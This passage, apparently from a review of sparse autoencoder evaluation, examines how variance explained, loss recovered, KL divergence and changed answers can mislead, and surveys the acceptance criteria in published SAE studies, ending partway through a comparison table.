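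Letting PC1 bypass the SAE does not make total variance explained more informative. The bypass SAE explains 99.98% of Qwen's total variance but misses 21.8% of the content variance. It also has no features for PC1, which passes through unchanged, so a good splicing result partly reflects a signal that the SAE never had to encode.

### Where the effect is weak

In the two Gemma-2 models, where w₁ was 70 to 78%, most of the top 50 features recurred without a bypass. Variance explained still made the reconstruction look better than it was, with a dominance factor of 3.3 to 4.5.

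PC1's share of the variance depends on the layer as much as on the model. In Pythia-160M, it is 10% after the first layer, over 90% through the middle of the network and 6% after the final normalisation. In Pythia-1.4B, it falls to 11% at the last layer, where 96% of the top 50 features recurred without a bypass. A single variance-explained threshold is therefore far harder for an SAE to meet at some layers than at others.

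Sometimes a single token position is responsible. Leaving out the first token of each text lowered w₁ from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2 and from 96.6% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. w₁ fell much less in Qwen-2.5-7B (99.9% to 99.7%) and Pythia-1.4B (95.7% to 91.6%), because their massive activations also occur later in the text.

Image models can have the same problem. In the vision model DINOv2, Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance and 34.3% of the content variance unexplained. In a version with registers, extra tokens that take over the role of the extreme patches, w₁ was only 4% and the two figures were nearly equal (42.8% and 44.1%). Variance explained makes the SAEs on the version with registers look far worse (57% against 99%), but most of that difference comes from the denominator, total variance. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025)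 found that a few dimensions held most of the variance in the image generator FLUX.1. SAEs trained on FLUX.1 without normalisation reconstructed adequately with fewer than 1,000 features in use.

### A comparison across model sizes

If larger models have more lopsided activations, variance explained can improve with model size while the reconstructions get worse. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports this pattern in Pythia models. Its single author trained only one SAE per setting, so it is weaker evidence than Delisle and Tan's repeated runs.

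The author trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using 10 million tokens for each SAE. At the middle layers with k = 8, variance explained rose from 0.807 in the small model to 0.961 in the large one. A score based on splicing fell from 0.340 to 0.235. The score is nonstandard:

score = 2 − (CE spliced / CE original)

The score is 1 when splicing changes nothing and 0 when splicing doubles the cross-entropy. A score of 0.235 means cross-entropy rose by 76.5%. Unlike loss recovered, it has no zeroed baseline, so the two are not comparable. The score also divides by each model's own cross-entropy, which complicates comparisons between models.

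In the log, variance explained was high for Pythia-410M because the total variance increased much more than the error did. The squared error per token was 3.7 times larger (161.3 against 43.7), but the total variance was 18 times larger (4,131 against 227). Measures that do not divide by the total variance got worse. In a second set of runs, the average cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction fell from 0.856 to 0.809, and the average length of the error relative to the activation rose from 0.506 to 0.574.

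The log also includes the participation ratio, which is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and n if it is spread evenly over n directions. At the middle layer of Pythia-410M the ratio was 1.18, which implies a w₁ of about 92% and a dominance factor of about 12. If the SAE reproduced PC1 as well as Delisle and Tan's did, the 3.9% of variance it left unexplained is nearly half of the content variance. For Pythia-70M the ratio was 3.96, which implies a w₁ of at most about 50%, so its SAE missed at most 39% of the content. By this rough estimate, the larger model's SAE was worse, which agrees with the splicing score.

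The evidence that splicing does more harm in the larger model is weaker. At k = 8 the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely (0.169 to 0.469 and 0.050 to 0.382), and they reflect only the choice of test text, not variation between training runs. The larger model scored lower at all six values of k, but by only 0.017 at k = 32. The author also estimated, by interpolating between the tested values of k, that reaching a score of 0.90 at the middle layers takes about 117 active features in Pythia-70M and about 188 in Pythia-410M.

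Undertraining may explain much of why the larger model scored lower. Its SAEs have more features to train but received the same 10 million tokens as the smaller model's. When the author retrained the k = 32 SAEs on 100 million tokens, the ordering reversed, with scores of 0.898 for Pythia-70M and 0.920 for Pythia-410M. At k = 8 the author retrained only the smaller model's SAE, on 50 million tokens, and its score rose from 0.340 to 0.670, so we can't tell from the log whether the larger model would still score lower with enough training. More SAE training does not change the denominator, because the total variance comes from the base model.

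### How centring and normalisation move a threshold

Researchers also compute the denominator of variance explained in different ways, so the same SAE can pass a percentage threshold under one formula and fail it under another. *Llama Scope*'s formula does not subtract the mean, so its denominator equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean, and a large mean raises the score. If the squared length of the mean is nine times the variance, an SAE that explains 50% by the centred formula scores 95% by the uncentred one, and a dummy that always outputs the mean scores 90% instead of 0%.

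*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) centres the error as well, by taking the variance of x − x̂ in each dimension. This removes any error that is the same on every token. An SAE whose reconstructions were always off by the same vector would score 100%, even if that offset harmed the model when the reconstructions were spliced in.

The choice of tokens can affect the score more than the choice of formula. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) excluded tokens whose activations had a squared length more than 20 times the median, which removed fewer than 1% of tokens. In four of their five models, the score changed by less than 0.03. But in Qwen3-8B, the excluded tokens accounted for most of the error because the SAEs reconstructed them badly. Massive activations can therefore lower the score as well as raise it.

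Delisle and Tan found both effects in Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs trained without extreme activations. The table shows the variance explained by the SAEs with k = 50, before and after removing the 0.8% of test tokens with the largest activation norms.

| Layer | All tokens | Longest tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2% | 76% |
| 18 | 77% | 67% |
| 30 | 93% | 72% |

With a threshold of 75%, removing these tokens changes the result for the SAE at layer 7 from fail to pass, and for the other two from pass to fail.

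The length of the test texts also affects variance explained, because first tokens make up a larger share of shorter texts. A published Pythia-160M SAE explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token texts and 88.1% on 2,049-token texts, although the unexplained share of content variance was slightly lower on the longer texts (17.8%, compared with 19.4%).

Rescaling the activations changes the weights directly. Dividing each activation by its own length, as Gao and colleagues do, stops a few very long vectors from dominating. For one of their GPT-2 SAEs, the content FVU was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original scale and 1.03 times after normalisation. Whitening, a stronger method, rescales the principal components to have similar variances. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening before training lowered the content error by 39% and the cross-entropy after splicing from 2.505 to 2.465. But it raised the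 total error to 2.4 times the standard SAE's, so a researcher who chose by variance explained would have picked the worse SAE. In GPT-2, whitening slightly lowered the content error but raised the spliced cross-entropy.

### What to report beside variance explained

Every score that divides summed error by summed variance has this weakness, whether a paper calls it variance explained, R², FVU or normalised MSE. Plain MSE doesn't divide by that large variance, but a few badly reconstructed massive activations can dominate it.

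The Pythia log recommends cosine similarity and relative error length as more robust measures. Both count each token equally, which limits the influence of a few extreme tokens but doesn't help when every token's activation is large along the same direction. In the two-coordinate example, a typical activation is (10, 1) and its reconstruction is (10, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.995 and the relative error is about 10%, even though the second coordinate is missing entirely.

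A report is more informative if it gives w₁ beside the variance explained, because w₁ is the score of a dummy that reconstructs only PC1. If w₁ is already above the threshold, passing means very little. The report should also give the FVU outside PC1, using the centred formula. That figure is still weighted by variance, so if the second component is also large, the researcher should repeat the calculation with both components removed. The report should state the rules for excluding tokens, the length of the texts and any rescaling alongside the threshold, since each can change whether the autoencoder passes.

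It also helps to report the error separately for tokens with large and small activation norms. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report an SAE on Qwen3-8B with an overall variance explained of 0.770. On the quarter of tokens with the largest activation norms, variance explained was −184, because the reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of the activations. Errors that large would push a pooled score far below zero, so the two figures were presumably averaged differently.

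## What does a ten percent loss measure?

A percentage limit on the damage from splicing, like a limit on variance explained, means little until readers know what it is a percentage of. "Under ten percent loss" can refer to accuracy or to cross-entropy, and in either case it can mean several different rules.

### Readings of an accuracy loss

Take a model that sorts inputs into ten equally common classes. It gets 80% of the test inputs right, and 72.5% after splicing. The loss is 7.5 percentage points, or 7.5/80 = 9.4% in relative terms. But random guessing would still get 10% right, so only 70 of the original 80 points reflect anything the model has learned. The spliced model has lost 7.5/70 = 10.7% of those:

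loss above chance = (original accuracy − spliced accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

The SAE therefore passes a ten percent limit if the loss is measured in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy, but fails if it is measured relative to accuracy above chance. The error rate also rises from 20% to 27.5%, a 37.5% increase.

The readings diverge further for very good and very poor models:

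| Accuracy before and after splicing | Points | Relative | Above chance | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% → 90% | 8 | 8.2% | 9.1% | 400% |
| 80% → 72.5% | 7.5 | 9.4% | 10.7% | 37.5% |
| 30% → 26% | 4 | 13.3% | 20% | 5.7% |

Chance accuracy depends on the task. If the model in the middle row had two equally common classes, guessing would score 50%, and the same fall of 7.5 points would be a quarter of its accuracy above chance. If 70% of the test inputs belonged to one of the two classes, a model that always gave that answer would score 70%. An SAE that left the model able to do only this would lower its accuracy by just 10 points, from 80% to 70%, so 70% is the sensible chance level there.

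Measuring the loss as a share of the original model's accuracy above chance is the best of these readings for judging whether the reconstruction kept the information the task needs, because the loss is 100% exactly when the spliced model performs at chance. This measure works badly when the original model is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then so small that sampling error can exceed it.

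### Ten percent of loss recovered

Many papers on language models report loss recovered instead, and a threshold of 90% on that scale is usually a weaker demand. Suppose the cross-entropy is 2 for the original model, 3 for the spliced one and 13 when zeros replace the activation:

loss recovered = 1 − (3 − 2)/(13 − 2) = 90.9%

The SAE passes, yet the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, has risen from 7.4 to 20.1, a factor of 2.7. Perplexity expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, so the spliced model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 tokens instead of 7.

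The score is high because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a cross-entropy of about 10.8, so the zeroed model in this example does worse than uniform guessing. An SAE that only brought the cross-entropy down to that level would score 20%.

Real SAEs show the same effect on a smaller scale. As a comparison for their own method, Zeng and colleagues trained a TopK SAE at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. The lowest score was 0.945, at the last layer, where the SAE increased cross-entropy by 0.389, a 48% rise in perplexity.

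The score can also rank SAEs in the wrong order. The layer 1 SAE increased cross-entropy more than the layer 2 SAE (0.099 against 0.075) but got the higher score (0.987 against 0.983). These figures imply that zeros raise cross-entropy by about 7.6 at layer 1 and 4.4 at layer 2, so the same increase lowers the score less at layer 1. A percentage threshold is stricter where zeros do less harm. At the first MLP of CLIP, zeros raised the loss by only 0.927, so a 90% threshold allows an increase of just 0.093.

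An SAE can nearly triple the model's perplexity and still score above 90%, so Xu and colleagues go too far when they take a high score to show that the SAE has captured the features most salient to the model's predictions.

Papers in 2026 still regularly use the zero baseline. Zeng and colleagues report it, as do Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *C²R*, a method for keeping one concept from being scattered over several features. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, uses it to test SAEs whose feature directions are zero in most entries, so they take little memory to store. The most compressed one on Qwen2.5-3B retains 84% of the loss recovered by an ordinary SAE, so if the ordinary SAE recovered 95%, the compressed one would recover about 80%.

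### Zero, mean and random baselines

The later layers never receive zeros in normal use, so part of the harm from replacing an activation with zeros may come from the unfamiliar input and not from the missing information. Using the mean activation μ instead avoids some of this, because μ keeps whatever is common to all tokens and removes only what distinguishes them. The centred formula for variance explained also uses μ as its baseline, so a score of 0 on either scale means that the reconstruction does no better than μ.

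A random baseline usually replaces each activation with one from another token. The values are then realistic in size, but the later layers receive information about the wrong text, which can do more harm than receiving none. The result also varies from draw to draw, so it needs averaging over several draws. Random noise could be used instead, but it can be as unnatural an input as zeros.

The percentage recovered depends on the baseline. Suppose the losses are still 2 and 3, but a random activation gives a loss of 10 and the mean activation a loss of 7. The same SAE then recovers 90.9% against zeros, 87.5% against the random activation and 80% against the mean, so it passes a 90% threshold only against zeros.

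The mean is probably the better default baseline, but an SAE can still raise its score a lot by reproducing one direction well. Fixing PC1 alone at its mean raised Qwen-2.5-7B's cross-entropy by nearly 6.

### The compute-equivalent scale

Gao and colleagues object that deleting the residual stream does so much harm that an SAE can score well even if it explains the model's behaviour very poorly. They propose asking instead how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to match the spliced model's loss. This requires a scaling law, a curve fitted to models of one family that relates their loss to their training compute. The score is the compute at which this curve reaches the spliced model's loss, divided by the compute used to train the original model.

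"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports two measures of the same 16-million-feature GPT-4 SAE. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's original activations, they recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting those activations to zero, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

A simple scaling law shows how they can both be right. Suppose the loss L falls with compute C as L = aC^(−b), where a and b are constants. If splicing raises the loss from L to L′, the fraction of the compute that remains is

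C′/C = (L/L′)^(1/b)

With b = 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, and an original loss of 2, a spliced loss of 2.24 corresponds to 10% of the compute. If the zeroed loss is 13, the same spliced loss gives 97.8% of the loss recovered. The SAE from the earlier example, with a spliced loss of 3 and 90.9% of the loss recovered, would correspond to 0.03% of the compute. Loss falls so slowly with compute that the last few percent of loss recovered account for most of the compute used to train the model.

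The compute scale also accounts for how much worse a given increase in loss is in a stronger model. Under the same law, an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to cutting compute to 0.3% of the original, while an increase from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to cutting it to 12%.

The main drawback of comparing a spliced model with smaller models is that most researchers don't have a suitable series of models. Gao and colleagues had one that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The result also depends on the fitted curve, and a spliced GPT-4 may make quite different mistakes from a smaller model with the same average loss. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the plain increase in cross-entropy as its main measure of fidelity, which requires neither a baseline nor a fitted curve. This is the easiest figure for others to convert, provided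 that the original loss is reported with it.

The table shows the increase in cross-entropy that each reading of "ten percent" allows when the original loss is 2. It uses the same invented baselines and illustrative scaling law.

| Ten percent of what? | Largest allowed increase in loss |
|---|---|
| The damage done by zeros | 1.1 |
| The damage done by the mean activation | 0.5 |
| The original cross-entropy | 0.2 |
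| The original perplexity | 0.095 |
| The training compute | 0.011 |

The loosest rule allows about 100 times the increase that the strictest one does. Real values will differ, but when someone reports "less than ten percent degradation" without naming the scale, readers have to guess the allowed increase within a range like this.

### Changed answers

Accuracy and average loss also hide changes that cancel out, whichever denominator is used. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and after splicing it gets 50 wrong that it used to get right and 50 right that it used to get wrong. The accuracy loss is zero however it is calculated, even though 10% of the answers have changed.

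*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes this point about compressed language models, whose weights have been simplified to save memory. It calls such changes flips and counts them in both directions:

accuracy loss = share lost − share gained

flips = share lost + share gained

An accuracy loss of 7.5 points therefore means that at least 7.5% of the answers flipped, but the true figure could be much higher. If 12% of the answers went from right to wrong and 4.5% from wrong to right, the loss would still be 7.5 points, but 16.5% of the answers would have flipped. This definition of a flip excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. With ten classes, many such changes are possible, so a stricter count would include every changed answer.

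The paper separates measures of a model's capability, such as accuracy and perplexity, from measures of its distance from the original model, such as flips and KL divergence. The distinction also applies to SAEs. If the purpose of splicing in a reconstruction is to explain the original model, the spliced model needs to repeat the original's mistakes as well as its successes, and a limit on accuracy loss doesn't require that.

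### When the reconstruction lowers the loss

Reconstruction with ScopeSAE, the method of Zeng and colleagues, lowered the cross-entropy by 0.20. This result is a good test of whether a one-sided limit is enough, because the SAE passes any rule of the form "the loss must not rise by more than X", however small X is.

The gain seems to be real, even though ScopeSAE uses the correct next token to pick the layer. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the model's top prediction instead, the loss fell by 0.206, compared with 0.197 with the correct token. The choice of layer doesn't produce the gain by itself either. When they applied the rule to SAEs trained separately on the nine layers it can choose from, the loss rose by 0.081.

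They attribute the gain to what the SAE leaves out. They split the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient of the prediction and a part at right angles to it. Adding the right-angled part back to the reconstruction raised the cross-entropy by 0.33, and adding the other part back lowered it by 0.11. So most of what the SAE had discarded was getting in the way of predicting the text. (A part at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect on the loss, so this result must come from curvature and other higher-order effects.)

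But the spliced model's predictions were far from the original model's. The KL divergence was 495, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE that raised the loss by 0.10. These values are probably sums over sequences of 512 tokens, because the KL term in the paper's fine-tuning code is divided by the number of sequences, not tokens. If so, the averages per token are about 0.97 and 0.21.

The change also varied by token, with the loss falling by 0.438 where the original model's top guess was correct and rising by 0.144 elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues describe this as sharpening, meaning that the spliced model is more confident in predictions that the original already favoured, which lowers the loss when they are right and raises it when they are wrong.

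A one-sided limit is therefore not enough if the aim is to describe the original model. ScopeSAE would fail a limit on the size of the change in either direction, but a similar SAE would pass it on harder text. If the original model's top prediction were right on only about 25% of tokens and the two effects stayed the same size, they would cancel, and the average loss would not change.

### KL divergence or loss?

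Researchers sometimes treat an increase in loss and a KL divergence as interchangeable. The formulas show when that is safe. For a given context, let t be the probability with which each token really follows in the text, p the original model's probability for it and q the spliced model's:

increase in cross-entropy = sum of t · log(p / q)

KL = sum of p · log(p / q)

The change in cross-entropy and the KL divergence differ only in their weights. If the original model predicted the text perfectly, p would equal t and the two measures would agree. Real models don't, and the two can even differ in sign. Suppose only two tokens are possible and one of them follows 80% of the time. The original model gives that token a probability of 0.6, and the spliced model gives it 0.8. Splicing lowers the cross-entropy by 0.09, but the KL divergence is 0.10.

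For many SAEs, the choice between loss and KL makes little difference. Gao and colleagues found that both measures followed a smooth power law in the MSE when they held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the SAE. The measures differ when splicing improves some predictions. Jin and colleagues found a loss recovered of at least 1 for most of their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, so splicing them in did not raise the loss. The KL scores of these SAEs, also on a zero baseline, were about 0.96, so the KL divergence was still about 4% of what replacing the activations with zeros causes. Zeng and colleagues later described their similar result as not previously reported for SAEs.

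The case for the loss is that it measures, against text from outside the model, whether the reconstruction keeps what the model needs to predict real text. A scaling law can also translate the loss into compute. KL, by contrast, penalizes every departure from the original model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues argue on these grounds that ScopeSAE's high KL reflects sharper predictions rather than a corrupted reconstruction.

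The case for KL is that an SAE is supposed to explain the original model, so any change to the model's predictions counts as an error, even one that makes them sharper. Improvements on some tokens can't hide damage on others, because the KL at each token is never negative. Zeng and colleagues' follow-up shows that lowering KL can conflict with lowering cross-entropy. When they retrained only the decoder, with a KL term added to the training loss, the KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, but splicing in the SAE now raised cross-entropy by 0.07 instead of improving it. The retrained SAE is better by the standard of behavioural fidelity, although its loss recovered dropped from 1.03 to 0.99.

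For validation, the argument for KL is stronger than the argument for the change in loss, but both are worth reporting. KL is also reported under different conventions. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports values between 350 and 400 for some SAEs and below 150 for others, which a reader expecting an average per token can't interpret. The direction of the KL also affects its value. Zeng and colleagues weight the logarithm by the original model's probabilities, while Jin and colleagues weight it by the spliced model's. If the original splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the spliced model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL is 0.51 when weighted by the original's probabilities and 0.37 when weighted by the spliced model's.

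KL is also hard to turn into a percentage. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared 802 configurations of compressed models and found that the share of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of the KL, so cutting the KL to a quarter only halves the changes. The conversion depends on how the KL is distributed across tokens. An average of 0.04 can come from 0.04 at every token or from 0.16 at a quarter of them and zero elsewhere, and under a square-root rule the second changes half as many decisions. KL put pairs of configurations in the wrong order only 0.2% of the time within one model and text collection, but 8.1% of the time across text collections, so a KL threshold from one paper may not suit another.

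Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, did better. The share of changed decisions was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of configurations. If the same ratio held for SAEs, a total variation of about 0.095 would correspond to ten percent of decisions changed. But compression errors and SAE errors may affect a model differently, so a researcher who wants to limit changed decisions to ten percent should count them directly.

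## Which acceptance criteria does published work use?

Researchers who publish SAEs rarely state what score would have made them discard one. Most report one or two fidelity scores and then use the features. Others compare SAEs with one another, look for the setting that does best on a task, or apply a numerical cut-off, which is the only one of these methods that can reject every candidate.

The splicing test dates from the first SAEs for language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* credits Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Cunningham and colleagues (2024) with early versions of it. Zeng and colleagues now call loss recovered and the change in cross-entropy "standard" metrics.

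*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also gives a reason to require a minimum reconstruction accuracy, because an SAE that cannot reconstruct the activations cannot be a complete basis for describing what they mean. This reasoning doesn't establish what the minimum should be.

### Reporting a value

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* trains an image classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, then trains an SAE on the classifier's last feature stage. The SAE explained 99.78% of the variance on test images, and the paper concludes that the SAE's code preserves most of the information.

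The aircraft SAE paper gives no L0, so readers can't tell how sparse the SAE's code is. The CLIP SAE that explained 98.7% of the variance used 598 active features to reconstruct a 768-dimensional activation, the same size as the aircraft activations. The aircraft SAE may be much sparser than that, or hardly sparse at all.

The study also ran the classifier on plain reconstructions, with no features deleted, as a baseline so that damage from the SAE itself would not count as the effect of a feature. It doesn't report the classifier's accuracy in these runs. Both missing figures matter for interpreting its main result. Deleting one of eight selected features everywhere in the image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average and changed no predictions, whereas blurring the image around the feature's location changed 22% of predictions. The paper attributes this to the classifier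 spreading its evidence over many features and locations. But an SAE with hundreds of active features could produce the same pattern by splitting one piece of evidence among many features.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports the increase in cross-entropy and the variance explained for a suite of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, following Gemma Scope. Averaged over layers, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on variance explained but generally made the increase in cross-entropy smaller. A researcher who looked only at variance explained would therefore pick the sparser SAEs and miss their larger increase in cross-entropy.

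Results also varied by location. Splicing did little harm in the first two layers, clearly more in the next few, and gradually less after that. SAEs on attention outputs tended to do more harm than those on the residual stream or the MLPs. At one early attention output, the SAE with 65,000 features explained unusually little variance at both levels of sparsity. The paper suggests that this larger SAE had split features too finely, and keeps the outlier in its results.

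It then uses the SAEs to steer the models towards refusing requests, and counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as an apology. Average fidelity doesn't measure whether the chosen features change the replies, which is what matters most for steering.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, judge their SAEs by comparison with earlier ones. They test whether chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, activates the same SAE features as answering directly. As a sanity check, they measured the FVU on Qwen3-1.7B, one of their five models, using one of their four question sets. It was 0.07 to 0.18 in layers 2 to 7, 0.01 to 0.03 in layers 20 to 24, and below 0.1 in most layers. They describe these values as comparable to or better than those in earlier work, and they do not exclude the layers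 above 0.1.

Published criteria are a weak standard when researchers compute the measure in different ways. These SAEs come from Qwen Scope, the collection whose scores Delisle and Tan found to be very sensitive to the choice of tokens.

Wang and colleagues' main experiment subtracts the shared features from the original activation and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. The reconstruction error stays in the activation, so it cannot cause the fall. This design does more to protect their conclusions than the FVU does. An SAE that fails a splicing test could still be useful here if it has found the relevant features.

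They also repeated the experiment with different SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B they increased the number of features from about 16,000 to 65,000, or cut the L0 from 105 to 46. The effects on individual questions correlated with the original ones at 0.80 to 0.91. This tests whether the conclusion depends on the choice of SAE, which a fidelity threshold can't do. However, all of these SAEs come from the same collection, so they could share a flaw.

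### Comparing SAEs at equal sparsity

Researchers who propose a new kind of SAE usually hold the number of active features fixed and compare it with existing SAEs on other metrics. Zeng and colleagues did this at several levels of sparsity and found that ScopeSAE's loss recovered exceeded 1 with 56 or more active features, while every alternative levelled off below 1.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to compare SAEs on equal terms. An ordinary SAE needs two features for opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", because feature strengths cannot be negative. The sign-aware SAE allows negative strengths, so one feature can represent both. The team compared it on two small language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, with a Gated SAE, which decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong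 it is.

Neither design lets the researcher set L0 directly, so Wieciech and colleagues trained each one at eight penalty strengths, with three random seeds, and interpolated between the results to estimate the scores at an L0 of exactly 64. They gave their own SAE 16,384 features and the Gated SAE 32,768. This is fairer than it looks because each of the 16,384 features can take either sign, which gives both SAEs 32,768 signed directions.

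At an L0 of 64, variance explained was close to the Gated SAE's at all six locations, ranging from 0.008 worse to 0.022 better. The share of dead features, those that are never or almost never active, differed more and was lower by 0.35 to 0.82. If Wieciech and colleagues had compared only variance explained, they would have found little difference between the designs.

They also changed the measure to suit the location. Loss recovered is close to its maximum for nearly every SAE on the residual stream, and at one attention output it is mostly noise, so they relied on variance explained and MSE there. They didn't compare loss recovered across locations. A single threshold for loss recovered would have been easy to pass on the residual stream, and passing it at that attention output would have depended partly on chance.

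A comparison like this can identify the best SAE without showing that it is good enough. In the comparison behind Wieciech and colleagues' recommended default, that version explained 72% of the variance. It was slightly ahead of the alternative, but both would fall short of a 90% minimum.

The choice of baseline also matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with SAEs in which some components keep their random initial values throughout training, at five L0 levels from 80 to 320. A good score is evidence of learning only if these partly random SAEs cannot match it, and comparing two fully trained designs does not test this.

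### Choosing a configuration by task performance

When an SAE is built for a practical task, researchers can choose its settings by how well it performs that task. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on embeddings (vectors that represent whole passages of text) to explain why a medical search engine ranked one passage above another. The engine compares the sparse codes of queries and passages without decoding them, so this is not a splicing test, and reconstruction matters only during training.

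The performance metric is NDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. With 128 or 256 active features, the codes kept at least 94% of the score of a dense version with as many active entries as the original embedding.

The codes did not score below the original embeddings, though. For the embedding model BGE, the originals scored 53.06 and the dense version 61.87. Codes that keep 94% of the dense score get at least 58.2, about 10% above the originals. The codes can beat the vectors they encode because Bouchacourt and Brison also trained them on which passages were relevant to which queries. Without that training, the codes did much worse on the same benchmark.

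The best configuration also depended on the test set. The dense versions did best on the clinical benchmark used for training. On three collections of questions from online forums, the BGE codes with 256 active features did as well as the dense version, and slightly better on average. Increasing the total number of features helped the dense versions only on the training benchmark. Selecting by that benchmark alone would therefore sacrifice sparsity without improving results on unfamiliar material.

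### Cut-offs

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) comes closest to a numerical pass mark for a whole SAE. It compares SAEs trained in six coordinate systems and tries to match them on quality of fit rather than L0. It sets targets of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 for variance explained on the data used for fitting. For each training run and target, it takes the first SAE checkpoint that reaches the target.

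The rule sensibly applies each target separately, so no conclusion has to rest on one number, and it picks versions without using the labels or the scores on held-out data. But the analysis was added after the SAEs were trained. It is also approximate because each run has only four saved versions, so one method's SAE might be at 0.91 when it first passes the 0.90 target and another's at 0.97. According to the paper, SAEs matched by threshold do not have exactly equal losses.

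Wieciech and colleagues use a much lower figure, half of the loss recovered, to describe training failures. In one configuration of their SAE on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, 3 of 24 runs fell below that figure, and variance explained fell as low as −4.3. They investigate the cause and recommend settings that avoid it. With the recommended safeguards and half as many features, the SAEs at the same location explained at least 98.5% of the variance. A cut-off at half the loss recovered is useful for spotting SAEs that failed to train, but passing it is weak evidence of quality, since nearly every working SAE at that location scores close to 1.

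Cut-offs are easier to find for individual features than for whole SAEs. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) evaluates 141 published SAEs using example texts meant to activate each feature. Some of the texts no longer did so, probably because they had been shortened. The study drops any feature that activates on fewer than 90% of its examples, and its main results also hold at the other cut-offs it tests.

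*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives thresholds for linking features to concepts but none for reconstruction. The study trained four SAEs with an L0 of 32 on two Pythia models and reports that they recovered 93–99% of the variance. To count as linked to a concept, a feature needed an "enrichment" score above 4 on one set of texts. On separate texts, the feature's effect on the loss then had to be larger where the concept occurred than elsewhere, by more than 1.96 standard errors. The researchers committed their analysis plan on 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls.

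They also point out that every feature they tested clears the enrichment threshold because they used that threshold to select the features, so they don't present this as a finding. Similarly, if a researcher trains an SAE until variance explained reaches 0.9, the final score of 0.9 is not independent evidence that the method works.

The reported 93–99% explained variance is weaker evidence of SAE quality than the feature tests. Delisle and Tan report that the first principal component alone accounts for over 90% of the variance throughout the middle layers of Pythia-160M, and two of the four SAEs are on layers 4 and 8 of that model. An SAE at the low end of the range might be only slightly better than a baseline that reconstructs only that component.

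*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fixed its measures and main comparisons in advance, including loss recovered for a TopK baseline with 13 random seeds. It tuned a training coefficient on separate pilot runs and labeled comparisons designed after seeing earlier results as exploratory. Fixing the measures in advance prevents researchers from choosing one because it makes their SAE look good, but a preregistered comparison still doesn't set a score that the SAE must reach.

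The study's TopK baseline would pass almost any limit on dead features, because 99.3% of its features were active at least once over a million tokens. Yet 75.4% of the features were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all were used equally. The study calculated that if features were selected at random, almost none would fall below a tenth of the equal rate, but 18.4% would fall below half of it. A cut-off at a tenth therefore identifies real imbalance, while a cut-off at half would also flag many features by chance.

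Wang and colleagues' results show why a threshold for recovered performance needs a similar control. They rebuilt the activation from only the features shared between reasoning and direct answering, then scored the probability of the answer against a baseline of zeros, as loss recovered does for cross-entropy. The shared features scored 1.05 on average. But on Llama-3.1-8B, random sets with the same number of active features scored 0.92 to 0.94, enough to pass a 90% threshold. About 13 of that model's 18 active features were shared, so any random set of 13 contained most of the shared ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, where about half were shared, random sets scored at most 0.14.

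### The criteria side by side

The table gives one result or range from each study. A dash means that the figure comes with no limit attached.

| Study | Base model | Measure and value | Active features | Limit on the SAE, and when set | What the SAE was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations* | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Variance explained, 99.78% | Not given | — | Interpreting features and deleting eight of them |
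| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | FVU, 0.01 to 0.18 | 100 | — | Comparing reasoning with direct answers |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* | Qwen3-1.7B | Increase in loss and variance explained, by layer | 80 or 160 (target) | — | Steering towards refusal |
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | Pythia-160M and 410M | Variance explained, 93–99% | 32 | — (limits apply to features) | Testing rules for selecting features |
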